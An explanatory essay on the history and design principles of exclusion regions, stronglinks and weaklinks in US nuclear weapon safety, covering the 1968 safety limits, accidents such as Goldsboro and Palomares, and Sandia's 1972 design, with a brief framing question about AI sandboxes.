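# Exclusion Regions in Nuclear Weapons and the Question of an AI Counterpart

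## What an exclusion region is

An exclusion region is a closed volume inside a nuclear weapon that holds parts needed for detonation. Its walls keep out any energy that could make those parts work. Energy can enter only through special switches, which block it until they receive a deliberate signal. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, developed the idea in the years after 1968. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports that all modern weapons in the US stockpile now follow it.

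Exclusion regions matter outside the weapons laboratories because they support strong safety claims. US rules require that a nuclear weapon in a plane crash or fire have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. AI developers also build barriers. They run programs in sandboxes, software environments meant to limit what a program can reach, and they disconnect some computers from every network. Whether these barriers could support similarly strong claims depends on what makes the weapon's barrier strong.

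### From separate parts to a sealed case

In a typical nuclear weapon, chemical explosive surrounds a piece of nuclear material. Electrical energy fires the detonators, the detonators set off the explosive, and the explosive squeezes the nuclear material until a chain reaction runs through it. The intended sequence cannot start without electrical energy at the detonators.

Crews protected early weapons more simply, by keeping the nuclear material in a separate capsule and putting it into the bomb at the last moment, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because no weapon existed until the crew put the parts together. But the method was slow, and it ruled out missiles, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight. From the late 1950s, designers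 sealed the nuclear material into the case at the factory. A sealed weapon contains everything needed for a nuclear explosion except energy in the right place, and that energy has to stay absent through decades of storage, transport and maintenance.

*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines a detonation-critical component as a feature of the weapon, such as a detonator, whose failure rules out a nuclear detonation. Compatible energy is energy of a kind and amount that could make such a component work. Designers enclose the detonation-critical components in an energy barrier, and the volume inside that barrier is the exclusion region. Electricity is the main concern, though *One in a Million, Given the Accident* (Weaver) also includes heat and mechanical impact. The barrier protects against electricity by acting as a Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that carries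 outside currents around its contents.

Usage varies a little. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, calls the barrier itself the "exclusion region". Plummer and Greenwood distinguish the region from the barrier, which is better because a barrier can have holes in it, and safety depends on whether anything harmful reaches the volume behind it.

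### A barrier needs a door

A perfect barrier would make a weapon perfectly safe, as Plummer and Greenwood point out, but also useless, because some energy has to get in when the president orders a detonation. The barrier therefore needs a door, and the two requirements for that door conflict. It has to block energy as effectively as the wall around it when shut, yet let energy through readily when open.

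The door is a stronglink, a switch that forms part of the energy barrier and lets energy through only on a deliberate, distinctive signal. Designers build stronglinks to keep working through shock, heat and high voltage that would wreck an ordinary switch.

A rugged switch must also respond only to the right signal, because accidents can imitate use. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one the crew has released, and a stray wire can supply the same voltage as a crew member's switch. The stronglink therefore requires a complex pattern of pulses that engineers have chosen because accidents and natural sources are extremely unlikely to produce it. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position. A weapon typically has two stronglinks with different patterns. One responds to human intent, and the weapon does not store its pattern, so a person has to supply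 it. The other responds to the weapon's expected flight path.

Plummer and Greenwood compare the stronglink to a combination lock. The comparison is only partly apt, because engineers judge the pattern by how unlikely it is to arise by accident, not by how well it would resist a thief with time and tools. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel on the US stockpile, distinguishes safety, security and control. Safety means preventing unintended detonations and releases of radioactive material, security means keeping unauthorized people away from the weapon, and control means preventing unauthorized use. The panel adds that measures for any one affect the other two. The exclusion region is a safety measure, while guards provide much of the security and separate coded devices are used for control.

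Doors also make the weapon somewhat less reliable. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem. The weapon must always work on command and never go off otherwise, but every feature added to ensure the "never" is another part that could fail when the weapon is ordered to work. This is a reason to have few doors and to understand each one very well.

### Three principles, and an argument about which comes first

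Sandia's engineers organize this under three principles. Isolation means separating detonation-critical components from compatible energy. Incompatibility means using energy or information that nothing will duplicate by accident. For example, Wolfgang says designers should avoid three-phase signals at 440 volts, because that is a common commercial power supply. Inoperability means that a component can no longer function.

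Inoperability is needed because no barrier survives everything. A severe enough fire will soften or melt the walls and the stronglinks. Designers therefore include a weaklink, a detonation-critical component made to fail permanently before the barrier or the stronglinks do. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break early in a fire, long before the steel head around it fails. If energy gets through a broken barrier after the weaklink has failed, a component needed for detonation no longer works.

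Donnell's definitions of isolation and inoperability depend heavily on the word "predictable." Donnell uses it only for behavior that is certain on the basis of knowledge and experience, and that rests on properties engineers can analyze, test, control and verify. A wire that happens to burn through in a fire may isolate something, but that is not predictable isolation, because in the next fire the wire may touch its neighbor instead.

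Wolfgang calls isolation the "first among equals" because the other two principles support it. Incompatibility keeps the barrier from being opened by accident, and inoperability takes effect before the barrier fails. According to Donnell, isolation is always part of the design because the intended path to the detonators must stay blocked until someone authorizes use, and because the components in a sealed weapon need protection from energy that arrives by other paths.

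Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, starts from the opposite end and puts incompatibility first. Brewer's procedure has four steps:

1. Make the weapon incompatible with every form and level of energy except the intended sequence.
2. Where some part still responds to unintended energy, isolate that part, or make it inoperable in a way that authorized users can reverse.
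3. Where the isolation also blocks the intended energy, add a stronglink, which Brewer describes as reversible isolation.
4. Where any of these features could itself fail, add a weaklink, which is irreversible inoperability, so that the weapon goes dead before the failure happens.

On this account, the barrier is needed only because the detonation-critical components can respond to something an accident could supply. Brewer's order follows the designer's reasoning, while Wolfgang's ranks the principles by what the finished hardware has to achieve. Both lead to the same weapon, but Brewer's order is more useful for applying the idea to another field because the designer has to say what the contents respond to before building anything around them.

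### The limits of 1968

By the late 1960s US agencies were quoting probabilities of accidental detonation that were hard to compare. Weaver describes the confusion. It was unclear whether a figure meant one weapon or all of them, or whether it covered a year or a weapon's lifetime. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, and others multiplied in the chance of the accident. Then two bomber crashes, in Spain and Greenland, scattered radioactive material, and Carl Walske, chair of the Military Liaison Committee, a senior body that set requirements for the weapons program, fixed the numbers and their units in a letter of March 14, 1968:

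- In normal environments, meaning conditions of storage and operation in which the weapon must still work, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, meaning accident conditions in which the weapon must only stay safe, the chance may not exceed one in a million per accident or exposure.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives its prearm signal, the first step toward authorized use. The Department of Defense gives dropping a weapon's container from a height of up to two inches as an example of a normal environment, and an aircraft accident, a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or a bullet impact as examples of abnormal ones.

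The normal limit applies to each weapon over its lifetime, so a stockpile of 10,000 weapons exactly at that limit would have a total chance of about one in 100,000 over all their lifetimes. Walske's accident limit applies once an accident has happened. The Air Force therefore cannot meet it by reducing the number of aircraft crashes, because it covers only how the weapon responds to a crash.

For these limits, a nuclear detonation is a nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT. Plummer and Greenwood use the same threshold for the energy barrier, which must block every form of energy at levels that could cause a larger yield. The limits do not cover accidents like the crashes in Spain and Greenland, in which the chemical explosive or the fire spread radioactive material but there was no nuclear yield.

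The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) repeats Walske's limits in almost the same words. It also requires that, if the chemical explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of exceeding the four-pound threshold be no more than one in a million. The design of the nuclear parts has to achieve this without help from any safing device, so meeting this requirement does not depend on the exclusion region. The manual's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, which does not imply absolute assurance.

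### Three locks and an ice cream bar

Wolfgang shows how the pieces fit together in a diagram of an imaginary warhead, which does not represent any US design. The outermost line is a thermal barrier. The exclusion barrier inside it keeps out electricity and is formed by the underside of the warhead's outer shell. Signals from the missile enter through a door at one corner, then reach three switches in series. The first is an on/off safety switch. The other two are stronglinks, drawn as a combination lock and a padlock. The weaklink comes after the padlock and is drawn as an ice cream bar. The weapon can fire only if the bar is whole and has the right size and shape.

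Each switch has at most one chance in a thousand of failing, where failing means opening too early. In normal environments all three protect the weapon:

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$$

That is the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose a truck carrying the weapon crashes and brings down a power line. Wolfgang assumes that the crash has damaged the on/off switch so badly that current bypasses it. The combination lock and the padlock remain, and together give $10^{-6}$, the limit for an accident. The ice cream bar has not melted, so it adds no protection. If the truck also burns, the locks will eventually soften, and safety then depends on the ice cream having melted long before.

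Wolfgang argues for two locks that each fail one time in a thousand, rather than one that fails one time in a million, because nobody could verify the single lock. Demonstrating such a low failure rate would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons themselves would ever need. A rate of one in a thousand can be tested, and two independent locks at that rate together reach one in a million.

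The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. In general the chance that both locks fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

and the last term equals one in a thousand only if the failure of the combination lock tells you nothing about the padlock. If the padlock failed one time in ten whenever the combination lock had failed, the pair would be good to one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse than the limit. An accident is just the sort of event that could tie the two together. Brewer gives the example of a single lightning strike that shorts one part, melts another and drives a third into an unsafe position.

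Designers respond by making the two stronglinks work by different mechanisms. Plummer and Greenwood would also like each to have its own weaklink and its own way of passing energy, but admit that lack of space often prevents this. Brewer says that where data are scarce, engineers must rely on reasoned judgment to establish independence, and asks them to justify it by differences in function, timing and physical separation. The figure of one in a million therefore rests partly on measured failure rates and partly on this argument for independence. The argument is good when the stronglinks differ physically and engineers know how each behaves, but Weaver warns that it gets harder to sustain as a system grows more complex.

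### How much may leak

The barrier is a solid line in the diagram, but Donnell states that some energy always leaks through, whatever barrier the designers choose. They therefore have to work out how much leakage they can allow. They can do this using incompatibility, which defines what the components inside respond to and how much of it they need.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let $E$ be the energy that an accident brings to the outside of the barrier, $L(E)$ the part that gets through, and $E_c$ the smallest amount that could make a detonation-critical component work. The barrier does its job as long as

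$$L(E) < E_c$$

for every $E$ that the accident can bring. Nobody has to get $L$ down to zero. Engineers need a threshold that they know, a leak that they can bound, and a comfortable margin between the two.

The margin widens if a better barrier lowers $L$, or if a component that needs a rarer form of energy, or more of it, raises $E_c$. Plummer and Greenwood describe efforts of both kinds, some to make the energy needed for detonation more specialized and others to make the stronglinks harder to bypass. If $E$ grows without limit, $L(E)$ will eventually exceed $E_c$ unless the component has stopped working by then, so the barrier alone is not enough. Assured safety is Sandia's term for a design that stays safe in any accident, whether or not the designers foresaw it. Donnell's definition of the term sets the same condition, that isolation must last until the weapon has become irreversibly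 inoperable.

An exclusion region works only if some amount of leaked energy is harmless. A stray current far too weak to fire a detonator can cross the barrier without danger. If any leak could fire the detonator, the region would need a perfect barrier, which nobody can build.

### Questions for other barriers

In the abstract of the conference paper that accompanies the slides, Brewer suggests that the weapon principles may help in other fields where failure has grave consequences. Whether they help in a particular case depends on the answers to six questions.

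1. **What does the barrier keep away from what?** In a weapon it keeps compatible energy away from detonation-critical components. The traffic that matters runs inward. A barrier around a computer may have to keep data in as well.

2. **In which forms can the harmful thing cross?** Brewer sorts the weapon's cases by route. The weapon's own power source could operate the detonation system, some other source could operate it, or an outside event could set off the explosive directly. A barrier that stops one form may do little against another, and a form that nobody has listed gets no barrier at all.

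3. **Does a harmless amount exist?** If it does, engineers can set a permitted leak and measure against it.

4. **What penetrates the barrier?** A penetration is anything that passes through it, such as a cable, a pipe or a data connection. Even a weapon in storage is not completely cut off. Walske's limits expressly allow for specified signals, such as those for monitoring and control, so the designers have to show that these cannot do the work of the signals that open the stronglinks.

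5. **How does the barrier fail, and what condition does the failure leave behind?** A stronglink that receives the wrong pattern locks in its safe position, and a weaklink that melts stays dead. The Department of Defense puts the general point well: reliability is about what must work, while safety is about how things fail. It prefers passive features, which protect the weapon whether or not anybody intervenes.

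6. **How does anyone check?** Donnell argues that nobody can test safety into a finished weapon. Tests in realistic accident conditions destroy the hardware and cost too much, the facilities for some of them do not exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident. The designers have to build safety in and then prove it to reviewers whose task is to challenge them. According to Plummer and Greenwood, an independent group at Sandia examines each design and does not grade it as good or acceptable. It lists the places where the design departs from the principles.

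## Bombs without an exclusion region, 1957 to 1968

For about a decade after sealed weapons entered the stockpile in 1957, engineers tried to keep stray energy away from the detonators without enclosing them in a barrier. They relied on open switches, the spacing between wires, and assumptions, most of them untested, about what an accident would do to the circuits.

### What the capsule had provided

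Weapons with a separate capsule needed no such assumptions. In February 1950 a B-36 bomber developed mechanical trouble on a flight from Alaska to Texas, and the crew dropped its bomb over the Pacific before bailing out. Weaver calls this the first recorded US nuclear weapon accident and counts four similar ones in the same year. None of these accidents could have produced a nuclear detonation, whatever happened to the wiring, because the capsule of nuclear material was not in the bomb. According to Plummer and Greenwood, a bomb without its capsule contained only a little natural uranium, so it would not have caused significant contamination even if its chemical explosive had gone off.

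Designers gave up this protection in stages. From 1952, some bombs had a motor that could insert the capsule. Donnell points out that once the capsule was aboard, an accident could assemble the weapon by running the motor or through mechanical damage, so safety already depended partly on keeping electricity away from the motor. Sealed weapons then removed the gap between the capsule and the rest of the weapon. They needed less nuclear material and less maintenance, and they were ready for immediate use. But the early ones had no safety feature in the nuclear package, and some designs could produce a nuclear yield if the explosive went off at a single point. An accident was also much more likely to scatter plutonium.

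The power supply moved inside the case at about the same time. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a veteran engineer's history of weapon safety, security and control, describes the new thermal batteries, which were inert until an electrical pulse started them and then delivered power immediately. Engineers called the resulting weapons "wooden bombs" because they needed about as little care in storage as a piece of wood. But a wooden bomb contained its own source of electricity as well as its explosive and nuclear material. Stevens observes that nobody could any longer clearly distinguish a peacetime configuration from a wartime one.

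### Open switches and wide spacing

The main safeguard was now the Ready/Safe switch, also called the arm/safe switch. It held open the circuits between the batteries and the parts that arm and fire the weapon. A small motor operated it, using 28-volt power from the aircraft. Engineers also left generous spaces between circuit paths and kept critical cables apart. Some weapons had sensors meant to close a circuit only when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery.

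Stevens's account suggests that the arm/safe switch did not at first get the attention it deserved. When one bomb's switch had a fault during development, Sandia vice president Robert Poole told Del Olson, the engineer responsible, that the schedule could not slip. Stevens takes this to mean that management would have accepted some loss of safety to stay on time. Olson's team fixed the fault before the deadline, so management never had to make that choice. Designers also disagreed about whether a bomb should have one arm/safe switch or two. They did not settle the question, and both versions went into the stockpile.

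In 1961 the three weapons laboratories published safety principles that Olson had written. Several resemble the later principles, such as placing components between energy sources and critical parts, and designing those parts to need more energy than most stray signals could supply. But one of Olson's two examples of isolation was a heat-sensitive fuse link, which was supposed to open in a fire. No barrier enclosed the critical parts, so safety depended on how many different switches, wires, joints and circuit boards would behave in an accident.

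Analysts tried to calculate that behavior. Plummer and Greenwood report that they commonly assumed a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon, and that soldered joints would melt in a fire and leave the circuit open. From such assumptions, they built large tables of probabilities and later fault trees, which diagram how combinations of failures could lead to a detonation. The models dealt with one kind of accident condition at a time, so they were poorly suited to a bomb that was crushed and then burned. Stevens recalls fault trees that gave overall probabilities of one in ten billion or less, although no body of data could have supported the numbers in them.

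### Goldsboro, 1961

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed and the aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The plane was on airborne alert, a program that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Three of the eight crew members died. Two 4-megaton hydrogen bombs separated from the aircraft somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet.

One bomb fell without its parachute and broke apart when it hit the ground. Recovery crews dug 50 feet into waterlogged farmland but could not find a piece that contained uranium. The other bomb came down under its parachute with little damage, and it was much more dangerous than the first.

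Sandia gave the reason in reports from February 1961. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has posted fuller versions of them online. As the aircraft tore apart, it pulled out the same pins that a deliberate release would have. The parachute opened and the thermal battery started. The bomb then went through its normal sequence until it reached the arm/safe switch, which was in the "safe" position. The bomb that fell freely did not get as far in the sequence.

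Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that Weaver quotes. The bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Jones wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" stood between the country and a major catastrophe.

The four mechanisms provided less redundancy than they appeared to, because their failures were not independent. As Donnell notes, an accident may mimic the flight environment, and such an accident can operate every device meant to detect a release.

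Goldsboro also shows that the most damaged bomb is not always the most dangerous. The smashed bomb had lost much of its ability to work, while the intact one needed only a change in one switch to detonate. Donnell makes the same point in general terms about severe environments.

In 1957 a board of military officers examined the sealed weapons then in development and made 18 recommendations. Sandia responded with reviews that led to a modification that, according to Stevens, would have improved the bomb's behavior in this accident. In January 1961 the modification kit was in the supply pipeline, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. After the crash, officials took bombs of this type off deployment until the modification was complete. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that safety modifications reached the weapons promptly.

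### How good was the last switch?

The Ready/Safe switch worked at Goldsboro, but Donnell reports that 25 Ready/Safe switches operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981 because of equipment malfunction or human error. According to Weaver, loose or shorted wires could apply the aircraft's 28 volts to the switch motor, and a crew member could bump the control or play with it out of boredom. Jones's memo noted several flights on which the switch had been enabled unintentionally.

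In 1962, for example, crews unloaded four bombs from an aircraft at an overseas base and found their switches in the armed position. Paul Souder, a Sandia engineer, spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in a junction box on the aircraft. The nut had connected an arming line to an old, unused radar-heating circuit, bypassing the cockpit control. An analyst would have been very unlikely to include that path in a fault tree beforehand. Stevens adds that the Defense Department did not class the event as an accident, since nothing had burned, crashed or exploded.

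The 25 inadvertent operations show that the switches could change position in several unintended ways. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many switches were in service, for how long, and how many inadvertent operations went unnoticed. The count also does not give the chance that a switch would close during a crash, which is what mattered at Goldsboro. For the bomb that landed by parachute to meet Walske's accident limit of one in a million, its last switch would have had to meet that limit on its own. Nobody had grounds for believing that a motor-driven switch running on ordinary aircraft power did so.

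### Bunker Hill, Palomares and Thule

On December 8, 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons was taxiing behind another bomber during an exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana. The other bomber's jet blast, the ice and the B-58's own engine power made the crew lose control, and the plane slid off the taxiway. Its landing gear struck a concrete electrical manhole box, and the aircraft caught fire. Parts of all five weapons burned. Contamination stayed close to the crash, and cleanup crews removed it.

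The danger at Bunker Hill was that fire and impact might damage insulation, circuit boards and switches, not that the accident resembled a bombing run. Donnell groups the accident with Goldsboro and concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in the same accident, possibly in the worst order. The order matters because a fire that destroys the battery early removes a source of energy, while a crash that damages the switches first may leave the battery able to work.

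This lesson seems clearer in hindsight than it was in 1964. Stevens remembers no particular concern among Sandia's weapon developers about how the hardware had behaved in the fire. The weapons had burned without a nuclear yield, which was easy to take as a sign that the design was sound.

Two further crashes attracted far more attention. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker near Palomares, Spain. The chemical explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium. Crews shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation to the United States. On January 21, 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the ice near Thule, Greenland, destroying all four of its bombs and contaminating the ice with plutonium. The Air Force ended airborne alert after the Thule crash. That reduced the number of weapons exposed to accidents but did not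 change how each weapon would respond to one.

Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, which is good evidence that the explosive in these bombs could go off in a crash without starting a nuclear detonation. The accidents are much weaker evidence about electrical isolation, because an explosion started by impact or fire does not test whether stray current could have reached the detonators and fired them as designed. Palomares and Thule also show a drawback of sealing the weapons, since there would have been no plutonium on board to scatter if the capsules had been stored elsewhere.

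### What burned circuit boards do

After Thule, Sandia created a department for nuclear weapon safety and put Stevens in charge. Its engineers began to test what earlier analysts had assumed. From 1969 to 1971, they and Sandia's materials specialists heated bare materials, such as the plastic coatings on copper wires. They then moved on to components encased in plastic, including printed circuit boards.

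The insulation was a serious problem. When typical plastic insulation decomposes in heat without oxygen, its electrical resistance falls sharply and permanently, so it can connect circuits that it separated before the fire. Every combination of circuit board and encapsulating plastic that the engineers tested had some range of temperature and heating time in which they should expect shorts between circuits. Solder was also unreliable, because it could melt out of a heat-sensitive link, as the designers intended, and then flow back and reconnect the wires.

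Another test contradicted the assumption about short circuits to ground. The engineers sent a very high current through the ground circuit of an encapsulated board, as a fault might. Charring and splattered metal created new conducting paths between circuits that were supposed to be separate. The fault made the board's behavior harder to predict instead of safely disabling it. The board belonged to a weapon that had just completed development, and the factories had made about five of them. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall those units, and engineers added fuses to stop such currents.

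Weaver also reports that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and that an impact or a stray signal could force a switch closed. The safety department displayed the damaged hardware in a "burned board" room for Sandia's managers and visiting defense officials. The display became a standard briefing, which Sandia engineers were still giving decades later as a conference tutorial titled *Nuclear Weapon Safety*.

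Plummer and Greenwood call the older method's reliance on such assumptions a "fatal flaw." The analysts had expected the accident to manufacture a safety device out of charred insulation or melted solder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives stray voltage a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a soldered joint, and gives the joint a one-in-a-thousand chance of still conducting after a fire. Multiplying them gives one in a million. If hot solder in fact reconnects the circuit half the time, the correct figure is

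$$10^{-3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2{,}000},$$

which is 500 times worse. More careful arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in a number that nobody measured.

Designers can sometimes count on damage to make a weapon safe, as they do with a weaklink, because they know how it will fail. Olson's fuse link falls somewhere between a weaklink and an ordinary soldered joint. Engineers intended it to open in heat, but they lacked evidence that the circuit would stay open.

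### What 32 accidents can show

The strongest evidence in favor of the older weapons is their accident record. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, including fires, high-speed impacts and explosions of the chemical explosive, and none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. This record counts against the idea that a crash was likely to set off a nuclear weapon, and it makes the relaxed reaction to Bunker Hill easier to understand.

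How much safety does it demonstrate? Suppose for simplicity that every accident had the same chance $p$ of producing a nuclear yield. The chance of getting through all 32 without one is

$$(1-p)^{32}.$$

This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 9 percent. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out a chance of a yield greater than about one in eleven per accident. Showing by the same standard that the chance is no more than one in a million would take about three million accidents without a yield.

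The figure of one in eleven makes the sealed weapons look safer than the record supports. Some of the 32 accidents involved bombs that could not have produced a nuclear yield because their capsules were absent. If only half the accidents are relevant, the record cannot rule out a chance of nuclear yield as high as about 17 percent per accident. The accidents also differed greatly, so surviving a fire on a taxiway is weak evidence that a weapon would survive a breakup in the air.

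A simple count of accidents also loses information. Goldsboro counts as one more accident without a nuclear yield, although three of the four safety mechanisms had failed to protect the bomb. Weaver cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who said after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. The odds were not necessarily similar, since the accident record is compatible with a chance of nuclear yield far below Russian roulette's one in six, but also with a chance thousands of times higher than Walske's limit.

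Military spokesmen claimed much more than this. After accidents, they described a nuclear explosion as essentially impossible, or so unlikely that people could rule it out. This confidence lasted well after the tests. In a 1974 briefing, Sandia used a board of burned and crushed parts to argue that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. According to the National Security Archive, defense officials reacted angrily because they saw the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile.

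Stevens's department also tried a computer program for tracing failure paths. They tested it on the circuit diagram of an electric stove, which was unclassified and had switching functions roughly comparable to those of an early nuclear weapon. The program ran on Sandia's fastest scientific computer, and the results suggested far more potential failure paths than anyone could examine. The department concluded that it could not predict everything an ordinary electrical system might do in an accident. Instead of asking how a weapon would behave in a fire, its engineers began asking whether it would behave as they had predicted, which required hardware simple enough to make such a prediction possible.

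## The 1972 Sandia design and its later hardware

Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (August 1972) is an early full account of the exclusion region. It describes a weapon whose safety would not depend on how most of its circuit boards burned. The short working paper came from the Sandia division that had been burning circuit boards. It names no authors, and Sandia restricted its distribution to a fixed list of its own staff.

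In the paper, the region encloses the detonators and the firing set, which supplies their electrical pulse. It has to keep out only electricity. The barrier that Plummer and Greenwood described in 1998 also has to block other forms of energy.

### Where the idea came from

Stevens traces the idea of combining a weaklink, a stronglink and an exclusion region to the division led by Stan Spray in mid-1969. Sandia published it internally by the spring of 1970 and briefed the Defense Department that year. Stevens calls the combination a "simplifying notion" and names no single inventor.

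Stevens recalls promising management that, with about half a dozen engineers and two years of funding, the department would find an improvement of orders of magnitude, or Sandia could disband it. Stevens is not sure management ever saw this as a real bet, but used it to motivate the staff.

Some elements of the design were older. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia department manager, had already proposed safety switches that would need a distinctive signal instead of the aircraft's ordinary 28 volts. Project CRESCENT, a study of a "super-safe" bomb that ran from 1968 to 1970, produced such a switch. In the version the 1972 paper describes, a crew member turned a knob to wind a spring, which generated the signal's pulses as it unwound.

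CRESCENT also tried to stop the chemical explosive from going off in a crash by putting conventional components inside a very strong, insulated case. Tests on scale models suggested that the bomb would have to be several inches wider and correspondingly heavier, which Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not accept. The explosive takes up much of a weapon, so armoring it means armoring nearly everything, whereas keeping stray electricity away from the detonators requires protecting a much smaller volume.

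Wolfgang gives a slightly different origin, crediting an Independent Safety Assessment Group that Sandia executive Jack Howard formed in 1968. In this account, Spray led the group's study of accidents, and the group then worked out the new approach with Sandia's systems and component designers. Stevens insists that Spray's division was asked to develop and promote safety concepts, not to assess or certify weapons. Both accounts start in 1968 and give Spray a central role. The 1972 paper's distribution list places Spray in the division that issued the paper, which supports Stevens on where the work happened.

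### What the designers wanted

The first of three goals Sandia Laboratories listed was to make the weapon's electrical system about as safe as its explosive and nuclear parts. Those parts had a small chance of producing a nuclear yield in an accident, which no switch could reduce. If the electrical system were much less safe than those parts, it would account for most of the total risk, but making it far safer than them would reduce that risk only slightly.

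The second goal was for safety-critical parts to respond predictably in both normal and abnormal environments. Engineers had to identify the properties that produced the safe response and control them during manufacture, because a component that failed safely in a test might not do so if the next batch used a different plastic.

The third goal was a clearly defined method of assessment that suited the design. When the department began looking for a new approach in 1969, Stevens wanted engineers to be able to put the safety hardware on a table, state how each item would behave, and invite skeptics to prove them wrong. Stevens wanted the argument to rest on demonstrated behavior because no data supported the small probabilities in the older fault trees.

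A demonstration like this is practical only if the table is small. The paper therefore emphasizes that the design also reduces the number of regions and components involved in nuclear safety. That number had been growing, because as the major parts of a weapon became more closely connected, more of them could affect a critical circuit indirectly. Engineers had to analyze how each one would respond to fire, crushing, shock, lightning, flooding and flying fragments.

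Spray's division had first hoped to predict, by studying materials, how the components inside the exclusion region would behave in severe accidents. Stevens describes an early plan, which he calls naive, to put this information in a handbook for designers. The charring tests showed how difficult this would be even for a few common materials, which was a strong reason to keep the region small and to be selective about what went into it.

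### Every conductor meets a switch

The central rule of the 1972 design is that a safety device must interrupt every conductor that enters the exclusion region. The rule is meant to prevent an electrical bypass, a path to the firing parts that does not pass through the stronglinks.

The rule has to cover every conductor because any wire can carry dangerous current, whatever its intended purpose. Suppose ten wires enter the region and nine pass through open stronglink contacts. The tenth normally carries only a harmless signal. In a crash, its outer end could touch a live cable while its inner end touches a firing circuit, and current would then bypass the nine open contacts.

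A stronglink needs wires to drive it, return it to its safe position and report which position it is in. These wires have to work while its main contacts are open, so they cannot follow the rule in the usual way. The paper calls for special care with them, such as separating them physically and electrically from the contacts that carry arming and firing signals, so that current on a monitoring wire cannot cross into the protected circuits.

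If the rule holds, premature signals in the 1972 design can reach the region's inputs without causing harm, because each one meets an open switch. At Goldsboro, the bomb's safety depended on how far such signals got.

Under the rule, every additional signal needs another set of contacts, and every additional wire creates another possible path for a short circuit. The paper suggests sending some signals through optical fibers instead, since glass can carry information across the boundary without conducting electricity. It also considers fluidic systems, which send signals through a moving fluid. Either would reduce the number of electrical penetrations without losing the information.

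### What the analysis can leave out

A bounded region helps because the analysis no longer has to predict the state of everything outside it. Take some invented numbers. If 40 components each end up in one of three conditions after an accident, there are

$$3^{40} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

possible combinations. If only six of them are inside the region, there are $3^6 = 729$ combinations to consider there. The other 34 components may short, melt or send current down the wrong wire, and the engineers do not need to know which. They need to show that the region stays safe whatever arrives at its inputs.

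The paper's reasoning about stronglinks uses the same simplification. Let $q$ be the chance that arming energy reaches the boundary in an accident, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the chances that each of two independent stronglinks lets it through, and $b$ the chance that a short circuit carries it around both. Then the chance $P$ that it reaches the firing set satisfies

$$P \le q\,(s_1 s_2 + b).$$

Earlier analysts spent much of their effort estimating $q$. The 1972 paper assumes that threatening signals are already at the boundary, which in effect sets $q = 1$. The analysis then takes no credit for the chance that signals never reach the boundary, and it no longer depends on a number that nobody could measure.

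According to the paper, engineers often lacked enough test data and estimated a stronglink's chance of failing at between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Two stronglinks at one in a thousand use up the entire limit of one in a million, leaving no room for $b$. At one in ten thousand, they use only 1 percent of it. The paper concludes that a weapon needs at least two stronglinks in series, but warns that two switches don't protect against a short circuit that bypasses both.

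Careful routing and insulation inside the region can make such a short less likely. The paper also proposes changing the form of the signal between the two stronglinks, which uses incompatibility to protect against a failure of isolation. If a stray wire joined the input directly to the output, it would deliver the wrong kind of current and the firing set would not respond.

Fuzes and other equipment can sit outside the region, but they must not produce the special voltages used inside it, even when damaged, or the distinctive signal that opens a stronglink. Designers therefore have to know something about the rest of the weapon, though far less than a full account of how it behaves in an accident.

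The calculation's weakest assumption, as Goldsboro had shown, is that the accident does not produce the motion that operates a trajectory stronglink. If the motion sensor operates, the remaining stronglink gives protection of about one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, well short of one in a million. One remedy in the paper is to lock the sensor until it receives a separate signal, which the accident would also have to produce.

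Designers' safety options depend on the weapon. An artillery shell accelerates violently and distinctively when fired, so a sensor can detect intended use fairly well. A demolition charge may experience the same conditions in use as in storage, so its safety has to rely entirely on human intent. The paper also cautions that adding safety features does not necessarily make a weapon safer, because they may interact or make a rugged device more fragile.

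### From electrical contacts to magnets

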